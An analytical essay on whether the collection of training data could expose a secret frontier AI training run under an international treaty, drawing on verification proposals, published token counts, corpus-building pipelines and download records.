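# Can the gathering of training data expose a secret frontier AI project?

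## The claim that gathering data exposes a secret training project

To build a large language model, a developer collects text in bulk, cleans it, and runs a program that adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. This first stage, called *pretraining*, uses the most data, and the prepared data is called the *corpus*. Developers measure a corpus in *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and the strongest models need trillions of them. Later stages, together called *post-training*, shape behaviour and skills with smaller amounts of more expensive material, including expert-written answers and *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are automatically scored simulated tasks that the model trains on. A *frontier run* is a training run meant to match or beat the most capable models of its day.

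Researchers who fear that increasingly powerful models could cause a catastrophe have proposed international agreements to limit frontier training runs. Rivals are unlikely to sign one unless each can check that the other is complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "verification", which covers anything that makes one party more confident that another is keeping the rules. The *verifier* is the party that checks, either a single state or an international body. Most proposals would have it look for computer chips.

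A search for a secret frontier AI project might also look for signs of data gathering. A state or company that trains a frontier model in breach of an agreement has to get its training data from somewhere. Doing so may leave purchase records, employees who could reveal the project, and traces of a *crawler* (a program that automatically fetches web pages in bulk) on other people's websites. On this view, a project could give a false explanation for its computers and still be exposed by its data gathering.

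### A data centre with a cover story

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Everybody could keep using existing models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing, so what follows is a thought experiment based on real numbers.

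Suppose the treaty is in force, and a company runs a data centre with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It declares that all of them do *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, but it is using half of them to train a new model. An H100 peaks at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, the 10,000 training chips would pass the treaty's limit in a little over a day and reach 100 times that limit in about four months.

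The company's effort is a *covert project*, AI training that breaks an agreement and that the responsible party hides from the others. Inference is its *cover story*, the permitted activity it claims to be doing. The company can use this cover story because its chips are *dual-use compute*, hardware that can serve both permitted work and prohibited training. The building is not secret. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that a cluster of this size draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They add that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it.

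A verifier who watches the chips closely enough would still catch the company. Under the draft treaty, monitoring starts with distinguishing training from inference, and inspectors have continuing physical access to the machines. It is unclear how well this would work against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to classify workloads from external measurements such as power use, but they think temporary access to the code could make it feasible.

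Some chips may also escape the system. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner tries to conceal them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-China deal called Plan A and estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If that share held for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 300,000 would go untracked.

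Evidence about data would help here because it fails for different reasons than evidence about chips, and it might also come sooner. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want reliable warning signs that alert the verifier to a breach before the offender has gained a meaningful advantage. Chip monitoring catches a training run in progress, but a project usually has to gather its corpus before the run starts.

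### Four premises

A *trace* is anything left behind by gathering or preparing data that others could observe, such as an entry in a web server's log, an invoice, or a recruiter's message to a chemist. For traces to expose the company in the example, four things have to be true.

1. The project must obtain data that it does not already have.
2. Obtaining that data is visible to someone outside the project.
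3. What that person sees has no good innocent explanation.
4. Someone is looking, and can connect the trace to the project.

A secret project may not need to gather new data, because it may have a *stockpile*, meaning data that it holds, or can copy unnoticed, before the prohibited work begins. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research under a treaty of this kind but could keep serving their existing models. Such a firm would have the best cover story available, and presumably it would also still have the corpus on which it trained those models. It would have gathered that corpus before the treaty, when doing so was legal, so the gathering would not have revealed a violation. A government starting from nothing would have no such stockpile. Either the firm or the government might also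 make up a shortfall with *synthetic data*, which an AI model writes or rewrites, or through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

People outside a secret project may notice its data gathering without knowing who is behind it. The owner of a website may see a crawler at work and have no idea who sent it. A seller of specialist data knows it has a customer, but it may never have heard of the treaty, and the customer named in the contract may be an intermediary. The verifier therefore needs access to what these outsiders know and some way of tying it to a particular organisation.

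Gathering data can also have an innocent explanation. Search engines crawl the web, and universities buy text archives. A treaty that permits small training runs also permits collecting data for them.

The claim needs all four premises to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up to serious doubt about the whole. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold about a quarter of the time. However, a frontier model needs many kinds of data from many places, and the verifier needs all four premises to hold for only one acquisition. This helps the verifier less if the acquisitions are not independent risks, and a project that has found one quiet way of getting data will use it again.

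### What a trace is worth

Even a trace that reaches the verifier seldom settles anything. Its weight depends on the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the trace is if there is a covert project than if there is none. A verifier who states her suspicion as odds can update it with one multiplication, which is Bayes' rule in its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

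The prior odds express what she believed before she learned of the trace, and the posterior odds what she should believe afterwards.

Suppose she starts by giving the company a 1 in 100 chance of running a covert project, which is odds of 1 to 99. A trace with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 99, or 3 chances in 102, which is about 3%. A trace with a ratio of 30 raises them to 30 to 99, or 30 chances in 129, which is about 23%. She would need a ratio of 99 just to think the project as likely as not.

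Her conclusion depends as much on her starting odds as on the trace. If she had started at odds of 1 to 9, for example because of a defector's hint, the same two traces would have brought her to 25% and 77%.

Even if a covert project would have to crawl the web, crawling is suspicious only if companies without such a project are less likely to do it, so the verifier needs both halves of the ratio. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for two traces, heavy web crawling by the company and an order for reinforcement-learning environments far beyond anything its declared business could use. The last two columns give the verifier's belief in a covert project, starting from one chance in a hundred.

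| Trace | Probability if there is a covert project | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Belief if she finds the trace | Belief if she looks and finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy web crawling | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Orders for advanced training environments | 15% | 0.5% | 30 | 23% | 0.9% |

The crawling is easy to see but also easy to explain. If ten out of a thousand such companies were running covert projects, six of those ten would show it, and so would 198 of the innocent companies. The orders are much harder to notice, since most covert projects in this example never place one that the verifier could find, but they are hard to explain away once she does. Debates about whether data gathering is "detectable" tend to blur how easy the evidence is to notice with how hard it is to explain away, and the second matters more to a verifier who wants to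 act on what she finds.

The last column covers the case where she looks for a trace and finds none. Its ratio is the probability of no trace with a covert project divided by the probability of no trace without one. For crawling that is 40% over 80%, or one half, so the odds that a company has a covert project halve if it does no crawling. For the orders it is 85% over 99.5%, or about 0.85, so finding none barely lowers her suspicion. A missing trace is reassuring only to the extent that a covert project would have been likely to leave it. A verifier who searches thoroughly for damning purchases and finds none should therefore be only slightly reassured.

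A 23% probability is far too weak for a public accusation, but it may be enough to justify a question or a visit. Scher makes a similar point about polygraphs, whose unreliable readings could still be a reason to investigate further. A competent project can also shift these probabilities in its favour, and will choose as its cover a legitimate activity that leaves the same traces. This makes the traces more likely in innocent cases, which raises the denominator of the ratio without the project having to hide anything.

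### The case for watching chips instead

Sastry and colleagues made the best-known argument that data is the wrong thing to watch. They compared the inputs to AI on four properties that make something governable: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its owner can exclude others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it comes from a few suppliers. They rated computing power high on all four. They rated data low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on excludability and measurement. They rated even human talent, which they call hard to quantify, above data on detectability, at medium.

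Sastry and colleagues' reason is that data and algorithms are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". A good is non-rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. A chip can serve only one developer at a time, and somebody had to manufacture, ship and power it. If a developer copies a public archive of text, the archive is still there and its owner has no loss to investigate. They call this the "copy problem", a name from earlier work. Supply also affects whether anyone could connect a trace to a project. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, which gives a verifier an obvious place to station an inspector, but text has no such bottleneck.

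Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar verdict by different reasoning in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They ask which resources a verifier could track without intruding on unrelated business, and rate each on how specialised it is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. They rate AI chips as relatively specialised and relatively large, and training datasets as "somewhat" specialised with a small footprint. A footnote explains that developers often use similar datasets, including large text corpora and human feedback, for smaller AI work. This implies a high number in the "if there is none" column of the table above, and is the most direct challenge in this literature to the premise about innocent explanations.

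Scher is blunter, calling data centres and chips "the only input with a notable physical footprint". He makes the remark while comparing covert AI research with the secret weapons programmes that intelligence services have hunted in the past, and judges AI research harder to find.

These arguments are persuasive about controlling data but less decisive about detecting its acquisition. Nobody can find a corpus on an encrypted disk, but other people may have been involved in the months of crawling and buying that filled it. Investigators routinely rely on logs, payments and memories, even though these have almost no physical footprint. Scher himself notes, in discussing search warrants, that researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments and so leave a paper trail.

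Sastry and colleagues also allow that an owner can keep data private until it is published. The copy problem is most serious for public text. The project must get unpublished material from someone who has it or pay people to create it, and by 2023 labelling data for AI was already an estimated $5 billion-a-year business. Sastry and colleagues' low score for detectability averages over these very different cases.

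### Data in the verification literature

The published verification schemes do little to settle whether gathering data exposes a secret training project. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and inspections, but none concerns the acquisition of data. Their section on financial intelligence is about hardware purchases. They do mention that a treaty might specify which types of data developers may train on. Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around three goals: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and ensuring that model tests are authentic.

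Baker and colleagues cover rules on data, but only for data that a developer declares and a verifier then checks. They also tabulate the employees who would know about each type of violation. For a hidden data centre, the list includes construction workers, security staff, chip suppliers and people in finance and procurement. It doesn't include people who collect or prepare data, unless they count as "AI researchers and engineers".

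Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms goes furthest. One is a review of training data on declared chips for prohibited improvements. Another, aimed at models that could automate AI research, might cap computer code at 5% of the training data. A third would keep valuable data, such as high-quality reinforcement-learning environments, from spreading to groups that lack it. The first two apply once the data is on a chip that the verifier can already see. The third is meant to deny data to a covert project, which could make the project need new data more urgently, but it does not involve watching anyone gather it. Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence work for finding covert projects, and either might happen to uncover a data purchase.

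Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which covers gathering or buying training data. This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because they considered only agreements that rely on controlling hardware, which would have excluded a scheme built around data. Four of the eight proposals are also the ones by Wasil, Scher, Baker and their colleagues, so the omission largely repeats what was already found in those proposals. It does show that the current schemes don't assign any verifier to look for data traces. The premise that someone is looking is therefore false at present, though a government could change that fairly cheaply.

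Most of these papers dismiss data for general reasons: it is small, easy to copy and widely used. They do not estimate how often a secret project of a given kind would have to go looking for data, or how often an honest firm would look the same from outside, and the likelihood ratio depends on both.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) comes closer to treating data as something regulators could use. It raises the possibility that a shortage of data could become the constraint on progress, which would allow targeted regulation. The paper doubts that data will be the main obstacle, because synthetic data keeps improving, but it makes an exception for specialised sources. These might prove essential for certain risky capabilities, and monitoring access to them could then be a key step. This exception is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that gathering data exposes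 a secret project, but it depends heavily on what data a frontier model needs.

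## How much data, and what kinds, a frontier model needs

The claim that gathering data exposes a secret project assumes that the project must obtain data it does not already have. How demanding that is depends on how much data a frontier model needs, and what kinds. The best evidence comes from developers of *open-weight* models, who let anyone download the finished model and often publish a technical report on how they trained it. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their token counts. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok cannot know how the company developed the model.

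### Published token counts

Ten reports from 2025 and 2026 give a figure for pretraining data. Four describe Chinese models: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025). Three describe South Korean models: *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *K2-V2* (2025) comes from a university in Abu Dhabi. The other two describe American models: *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), from the company Arcee AI, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

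| Model | Pretraining tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | *GLM-5* |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 trillion | *JoyAI-LLM Flash* |
| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion, drawn from a corpus of 20 trillion | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | *Kimi K2* |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |
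| K2-V2 | 12 trillion | *K2-V2* |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | Ettinger and colleagues |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. Each developer has its own *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens, and Motif 3's can merge several words into one token. With other tokenisers, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Motif 3*. Some counts include *midtraining*, an intermediate training stage that uses more carefully selected material. They also include text used more than once and synthetic data, such as the more than 8 trillion tokens that Arcee's data supplier generated.

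Bigger models do not always train on more text. JoyAI-LLM Flash has 48 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but it trained on a third more tokens than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues say that their 32-billion-parameter model comes close to matching Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size with about a sixth of the training tokens. That implies Qwen 3 trained on roughly 35 trillion tokens, more than any model in the table.

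The two models at the top of the table were near the frontier when they came out. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months. GLM-5's developers found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average over eight benchmarks. So in the first half of 2026, about 30 trillion tokens were enough to get within months of the frontier. Closed developers and newer open models may use far more. Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.

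A training run on that much text can still be short. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the speed assumed earlier, the company secretly training on 10,000 chips would need about eleven days. Chip inspectors would have only that long to catch the run, which makes earlier warning from data gathering more valuable.

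### From web crawl to finished corpus

Ettinger and colleagues published the data and processing code behind Olmo 3, so others can trace how raw web pages became training tokens. Most of their text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so they did not need their own crawler for it. They took 104 snapshots dating from mid-2013 to December 2024, then used software to remove each page's formatting code and keep the text. This left 252.6 billion documents, many of which were copies of the same page from different years.

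They discarded nearly all of these. The first filters removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, and documents that were repetitive or consisted largely of symbols. A small classifier then kept only English documents.

Removing duplicates took three passes. The first computed a numerical fingerprint of each document and kept one document per fingerprint. The second compared short sequences of tokens to find near-copies, such as an article that appears on two sites with different headers. The third cut out passages of 500 or more bytes that recurred across documents, which are often menus and other boilerplate.

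| Step | Share of the original documents removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 1% | 99% |
| Too short or too long | 40% | 59% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22% | 37% |
| Internal repetition | 13% | 24% |
| Nothing left after deleting boilerplate lines | 3% | 21% |
| Not in English | 2% | 19% |
| Badly formed sentences | 4% | 15% |
| Exact copies | 10% | 5% |
| Near-copies | 1% | 4% |
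| Repeated passages | under 0.1% (but 14% of the remaining text) | 4% |

The shares in the table are rounded, and they depend on the order of the steps. For example, exact copies made up 10% of the original documents but 67% of those that reached that step. The English filter came late and removed about a ninth of what was left. A developer who wanted a multilingual model would keep more. After all the steps, 9.7 billion documents remained, with about 8.1 trillion tokens. The developers of K2-V2 used a similar process to reduce 99 Common Crawl snapshots to 6.4 billion documents.

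Ettinger and colleagues ran all the filters that come before the search for duplicates in about 1,030 hours on rented cloud machines, at a cost of about $11,300. A cloud bill that small would not make anyone suspect a frontier training run.

They did run their own crawler for academic PDFs. It collected 238 million distinct files, of which 108 million (45%) survived extraction and filtering, compared with 4% of the web pages. PDFs are also much longer, so the crawl yielded about 4,000 usable tokens per file collected, while the web archive yielded about 32 per document. The archive's figure is lowered by the many pages it holds several times over, but the gap is so wide that the amount of text a project wants is a poor guide to how much crawling it must do. A crawl of well-chosen sites can collect a lot of good text with comparatively few downloads.

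To decide how much of each source to use, Ettinger and colleagues next trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures. They fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture and chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. For web pages, this greatly increased the share of text about science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they threw away the 40% of text that a classifier rated lowest and repeated the best text up to seven times. The finished mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code, and the rest from mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopaedias.

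Published token counts overstate how much distinct text a developer has to find, because models train on some text more than once. The 409 billion tokens of code in Olmo 3's mixture came from a pool of 137 billion, so the model trained on each piece about three times on average. For mathematical web pages, the average was more than four times. In small-scale tests, repeating the best text worked better than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% and repeating that evenly. A project short of good text can therefore repeat what it has, although Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit faded quickly after a handful of repetitions.

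Developers also remove test questions from the training data, because a model that has already seen them will get misleadingly high scores. Ettinger and colleagues did this at the midtraining stage. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash did it while filtering web pages and found that they were deleting too much, so they added a list of phrases for the filter to ignore. A secret project would have the same reason to remove test questions, since it also needs to know whether its model works.

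Finally, the tokeniser converts the text into a sequence of numbers, one for each token. Sirovatka and colleagues built theirs from a 48-gigabyte sample. Its tokens average 4.8 bytes of text on English web pages and 3.7 on transcripts of a model's reasoning.

Only the crawling has to involve outsiders who might notice something. Text extraction and all later steps can run on machines that the developer owns, or rents from a cloud provider with no particular reason to inspect the work. A project that starts from someone else's crawl never sends requests to the original websites.

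### The size of a corpus

A finished corpus takes up little space. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 different tokens, and the vocabularies of recent tokenisers usually contain more than 100,000, so four bytes per token is a reasonable assumption. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the same figure. The arithmetic for 20 trillion tokens is:

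20 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 80 trillion bytes = 80 terabytes

The largest hard disks for data centres hold about 30 terabytes. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take 132 terabytes, or five of these disks. Storing the corpus as ordinary text would take about the same space. Olmo 3's filtered web pages, for example, come to 36.5 terabytes uncompressed, or about 4.5 bytes per token.

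The raw crawl behind such a corpus is far larger. If each of Olmo 3's 252.6 billion documents originally took up 40 kilobytes, an illustrative assumption, they would fill about 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes), more than 400 times the size of the final mixture.

Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, downloading the 10 petabytes of raw pages would take about three months, while copying the finished 80-terabyte corpus would take about 18 hours. A project that builds its corpus from raw pages must move and store so much data that a network operator might notice. If it can get hold of a finished corpus instead, it could copy the files in less than a day or carry them out of a building on drives in a bag.

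### Specialised data for post-training

Post-training draws on several kinds of data. Worked solutions, written by human experts or stronger models, give the model examples to imitate. Graded answers teach it which responses are better. Agent transcripts record a person or a model carrying out a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In reinforcement-learning environments, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

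All this takes up very little space compared with the bulk text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* compares the data sizes of the stages for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model, at four bytes per token.

| Stage | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens (32 terabytes) | 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 terabytes) |
| Midtraining | 3.2 trillion tokens (12.8 terabytes) | 150 billion tokens (600 gigabytes) |
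| Post-training | 37.5 billion tokens (150 gigabytes) | 45 billion tokens (180 gigabytes) |

Post-training data makes up less than 1% of the tokens for both models and would fit on a memory stick. The sets can also contain few examples. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video site Bilibili. Its developers gathered more than ten million instruction-response pairs and kept fewer than 100,000 for the main fine-tuning stage.

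Token counts understate the importance of reinforcement learning, though. An environment is software in which the model produces its own training text as it works on a task. One environment can generate any amount of text, but collecting more text is no substitute for building another environment. Development time is a somewhat better measure. Olmo 3's largest model took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version, and about nine of those days (16%) went to post-training, including repeated runs with different settings.

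Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" is the idea that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. If this were true, a secret project could use just bulk text and a small set of examples, without the expert-written solutions or training environments whose purchase might be hardest to explain.

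Several experiments are evidence against a strong version of this. Li and colleagues trained two versions of their model that differed only in their data. One received data written as instructions and answers during the last 400 billion of its 2.8 trillion tokens, while the other received only natural text. The first averaged 64.9 over six tests and the second 50.6. Li and colleagues describe this as inflating benchmark scores, since such data resembles the tests, so some of the gain probably comes from practice at the format. The model is also tiny by current standards.

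Ettinger and colleagues ran many similar small experiments to choose their midtraining data. In one, they used another AI model to write 1.14 billion tokens of new problems and solutions modelled on the training questions of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. That is about 1/5,000 the size of the pretraining mixture. Training on these tokens and an equal amount of web text raised their model's MATH score by 13 points. Of the 25 sources of mathematical data they tested, the smallest gave the most improvement per token. The most narrowly targeted sources slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

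The gap between two generations of the same laboratory's 32-billion-parameter models is larger. Olmo 2's instruction-following version scored 4.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and Olmo 3.1's reasoning version scored 80.6%. On PopQA, which tests recall of specific facts, the score fell from 37.2% to 30.9%. Ettinger and colleagues changed the data at every stage, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one stage. But the results are what one would expect if bulk text mainly provides factual knowledge and the later stages provide much of the reasoning skill.

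Bulk text is still necessary. Base-model training took more than 90% of Olmo 3's computing power, and better pretraining also makes the later stages work better. The developers of the coding model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and continued its pretraining on a large, mostly code-based dataset before moving on to reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this step on a smaller model, in which copies given more of the extra pretraining performed better after reinforcement learning. A project with plenty of either bulk text or later-stage data therefore still benefits from more of the other.

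Developers of recent models seem to put much of their new effort into specialised data. A.X K2 largely kept the mix of sources used for its developers' previous model. The main changes were new synthetic data and a much larger share of agent transcripts, whole software projects and long documents. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained GLM-5 on long agent tasks in a midtraining stage, then used three rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour. Kimi K2's developers built a large pipeline to produce agent data and trained the model in both real and simulated environments.

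A secret project that can copy a good corpus meets most of its need for bulk text at once. But its need for specialised data consists of many small requirements, and meeting one does little for the others. DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest example. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each area, including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each expert learned first from high-quality examples in its area and then through reinforcement learning with a scoring method built for that area. DeepSeek then merged the experts by training a single model to imitate them.

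A project that wanted a general frontier model would have to assemble a package like this for every skill that matters to it, and each package might require it to buy something, hire someone or ask for help. A project that only wanted a very good programmer, or a model for one military or scientific purpose, would need far fewer packages. It could also start from an open-weight model, as Composer 2 did, and so remove most of its need for bulk text. The premise that a project must obtain new data is therefore most plausible for a general model and least plausible for a narrow one built on an existing model.

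## Data a project may already hold

If a covert project to build a general frontier model already has trillions of tokens of text, or can copy them from a source nobody monitors, it does not need to run a crawler that website owners might notice. That text would make up most of the data it needs by volume, but would include little of the specialised data it needs.

### Public archives and ready-made corpora

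Anyone can copy a large part of the public web from a single organisation. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive supplied most of Olmo 3's text, has collected web pages since 2008. The archive holds more than 10 petabytes according to Common Crawl, and over 300 billion pages according to AWS, the Amazon cloud business that stores it for free. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. The compressed plain text of that crawl would fit on one hard disk.

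Other groups have already done much of the processing. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of every page that Common Crawl had gathered before 2023 and published it as DCLM-Pool. It contains 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, about seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. Compressed, it takes up 370 terabytes, which would fill 13 large hard disks. DCLM-Pool is unfiltered, but the researchers also released their filtering software and a selection of the best text.

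*FineWeb* is closer to a finished product. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made it by filtering Common Crawl's English pages and released 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. By July 2025, newer crawls had brought the total to 18.5 trillion tokens, or about 50 terabytes.

| Corpus | Released | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 160 billion | English text from one Common Crawl snapshot |
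| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 600 billion | Filtered web text |
| RedPajama-v2 | 2023 | 30 trillion | Lightly processed web text in several languages |
| The Stack v2 | 2024 | 900 billion | Computer code |
| DCLM-Pool | 2024 | 240 trillion | Unfiltered web text from before 2023 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | Best text from DCLM-Pool |
| FineWeb | 2024, updated 2025 | 18.5 trillion | Filtered English web text |

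Companies build large corpora this way. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a model from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The model's web text came from Common Crawl pages gathered up to October 2025, and its code came mainly from The Stack v2 and the code-sharing site GitHub. JD.com added tens of millions of PDFs and a large amount of synthetic data. The model is too small to count as frontier, but its corpus is nearly three-quarters the size of GLM-5's.

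The token counts in the table are too high as a measure of distinct text. Hugging Face removed near-copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that Common Crawl fetched in ten different months can appear in FineWeb ten times. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar English corpus whose makers had searched for near-copies across all 99 snapshots, which removed 80% of the text and left 4.83 trillion tokens. The free supply of distinct, reasonably clean English web text is therefore probably closer to 5 trillion tokens than to 18 trillion. A project that wanted 30 trillion would have to add other languages, code and documents, loosen its filters, or train on the same text several times.

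### Text that companies and governments hold

Existing developers have larger and cleaner corpora. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), Alibaba trained even its smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. A firm like this could start a prohibited run without gathering more bulk text.

Such a firm would also keep receiving new text if the treaty let it go on serving its models, because users paste articles, code and documents into their conversations every day. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that a developer training on these conversations could pick up text from sites that forbid its training crawler. Outsiders would see only a chatbot service that the treaty permits.

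Search companies hold still more of the web. Google has long said publicly that its search index contains hundreds of billions of pages and exceeds 100 petabytes, about ten times the size of Common Crawl's archive. A developer would still have to extract and filter the text to make a training corpus, but the index covers sites that AI developers cannot easily reach. In the million most visited websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% barred OpenAI's training crawler entirely and 9.5% barred Common Crawl's, while only 4.0% barred Google's search crawler. Another 8.9% used a setting called Google-Extended to tell Google not to use their pages for AI. That setting doesn't stop the search crawler from fetching the pages, so Google may already have the text and is only promising not to train on it.

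Governments can order companies to hand over data, and some build collections of their own. China's National Data Administration, set up in 2023 to promote the use of data across the economy, announced in August 2025 that the country had built more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling over 400 petabytes. These cover many industries and many kinds of data besides text, so the total is a poor guide to how many tokens a language model could use. Such collections matter more for specialised models, because a government that has already collected medical or industrial records could train a narrow model on them without approaching an outside seller.

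### Why nuclear accounting does not carry over

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a well-established method for watching a stockpile. Governments keep books on their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare the books with what they measure. For any plant and period, the calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, so it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 511, then 9 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is more than the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors make this figure less certain at large plants, but the method works in principle because anyone who takes plutonium leaves less behind.

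If somebody copies an 80-terabyte corpus from a developer's servers, the developer still has 80 terabytes, so the calculation gives zero, as it would if nothing had been copied. An inspector who checked every file against a digital fingerprint would learn only that the original was intact.

A verifier trying to account for training text has no reliable starting figure. Inspectors can work out roughly how much plutonium a reactor has produced, but nobody knows how many copies of the text dataset DCLM-Pool exist, and a developer could hide one by leaving it off the books. To find out where text has gone, a verifier has to look for records of the copying itself.

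### What a download records

Those records exist, but different organisations hold them. Nagel (2022), in *Introducing CloudFront as a new way to access Common Crawl data*, announced that users who read the archive from inside Amazon's cloud would need an Amazon account, while everybody else could download it over the web. Replying to a question in Creston's *S3 download cost from CommonCrawl?* (2022), Nagel confirmed that both routes were free and described the web route as anonymous. Amazon should therefore be able to identify the account behind a download inside its cloud. For a web download, it would normally have only an internet address and whatever name the downloading software supplied.

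Common Crawl has even less information. Common Crawl (2025) describes an incident on 4 July 2025, when "someone" began making 100,000 requests a second to a service that can handle a few thousand. Staff could see that the requests came from inside the United States and that each was for part of a file, as if to collect pages in one language. They could also see the software's declared name, and they blocked it in the hope that its owner would get in touch. Amazon shows them only limited information about requests, so they couldn't identify the owner even of such a conspicuous download.

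Amazon might have had more information, and an American court could probably have ordered it to disclose that information. A foreign verifier would need American cooperation, and Amazon's logs would still not record copies made elsewhere. Common Crawl also keeps the archive on several academic cloud platforms around the world, and in 2026 it put the April crawl on Hugging Face as an experiment. Users also make their own copies. One copy of FineWeb, posted by another Hugging Face user, had 4,318 recorded downloads in a month.

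Suppose a verifier did obtain all the logs. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of its data. If 64% of innocent AI developers download such data, and every covert project does too, the likelihood ratio of a download is:

1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6

The download would raise a suspicion of 1% to only about 1.6%. It would be stronger evidence if it came from an organisation with no declared interest in AI, such as a shipping company, but a competent project would avoid using such an organisation as its front.

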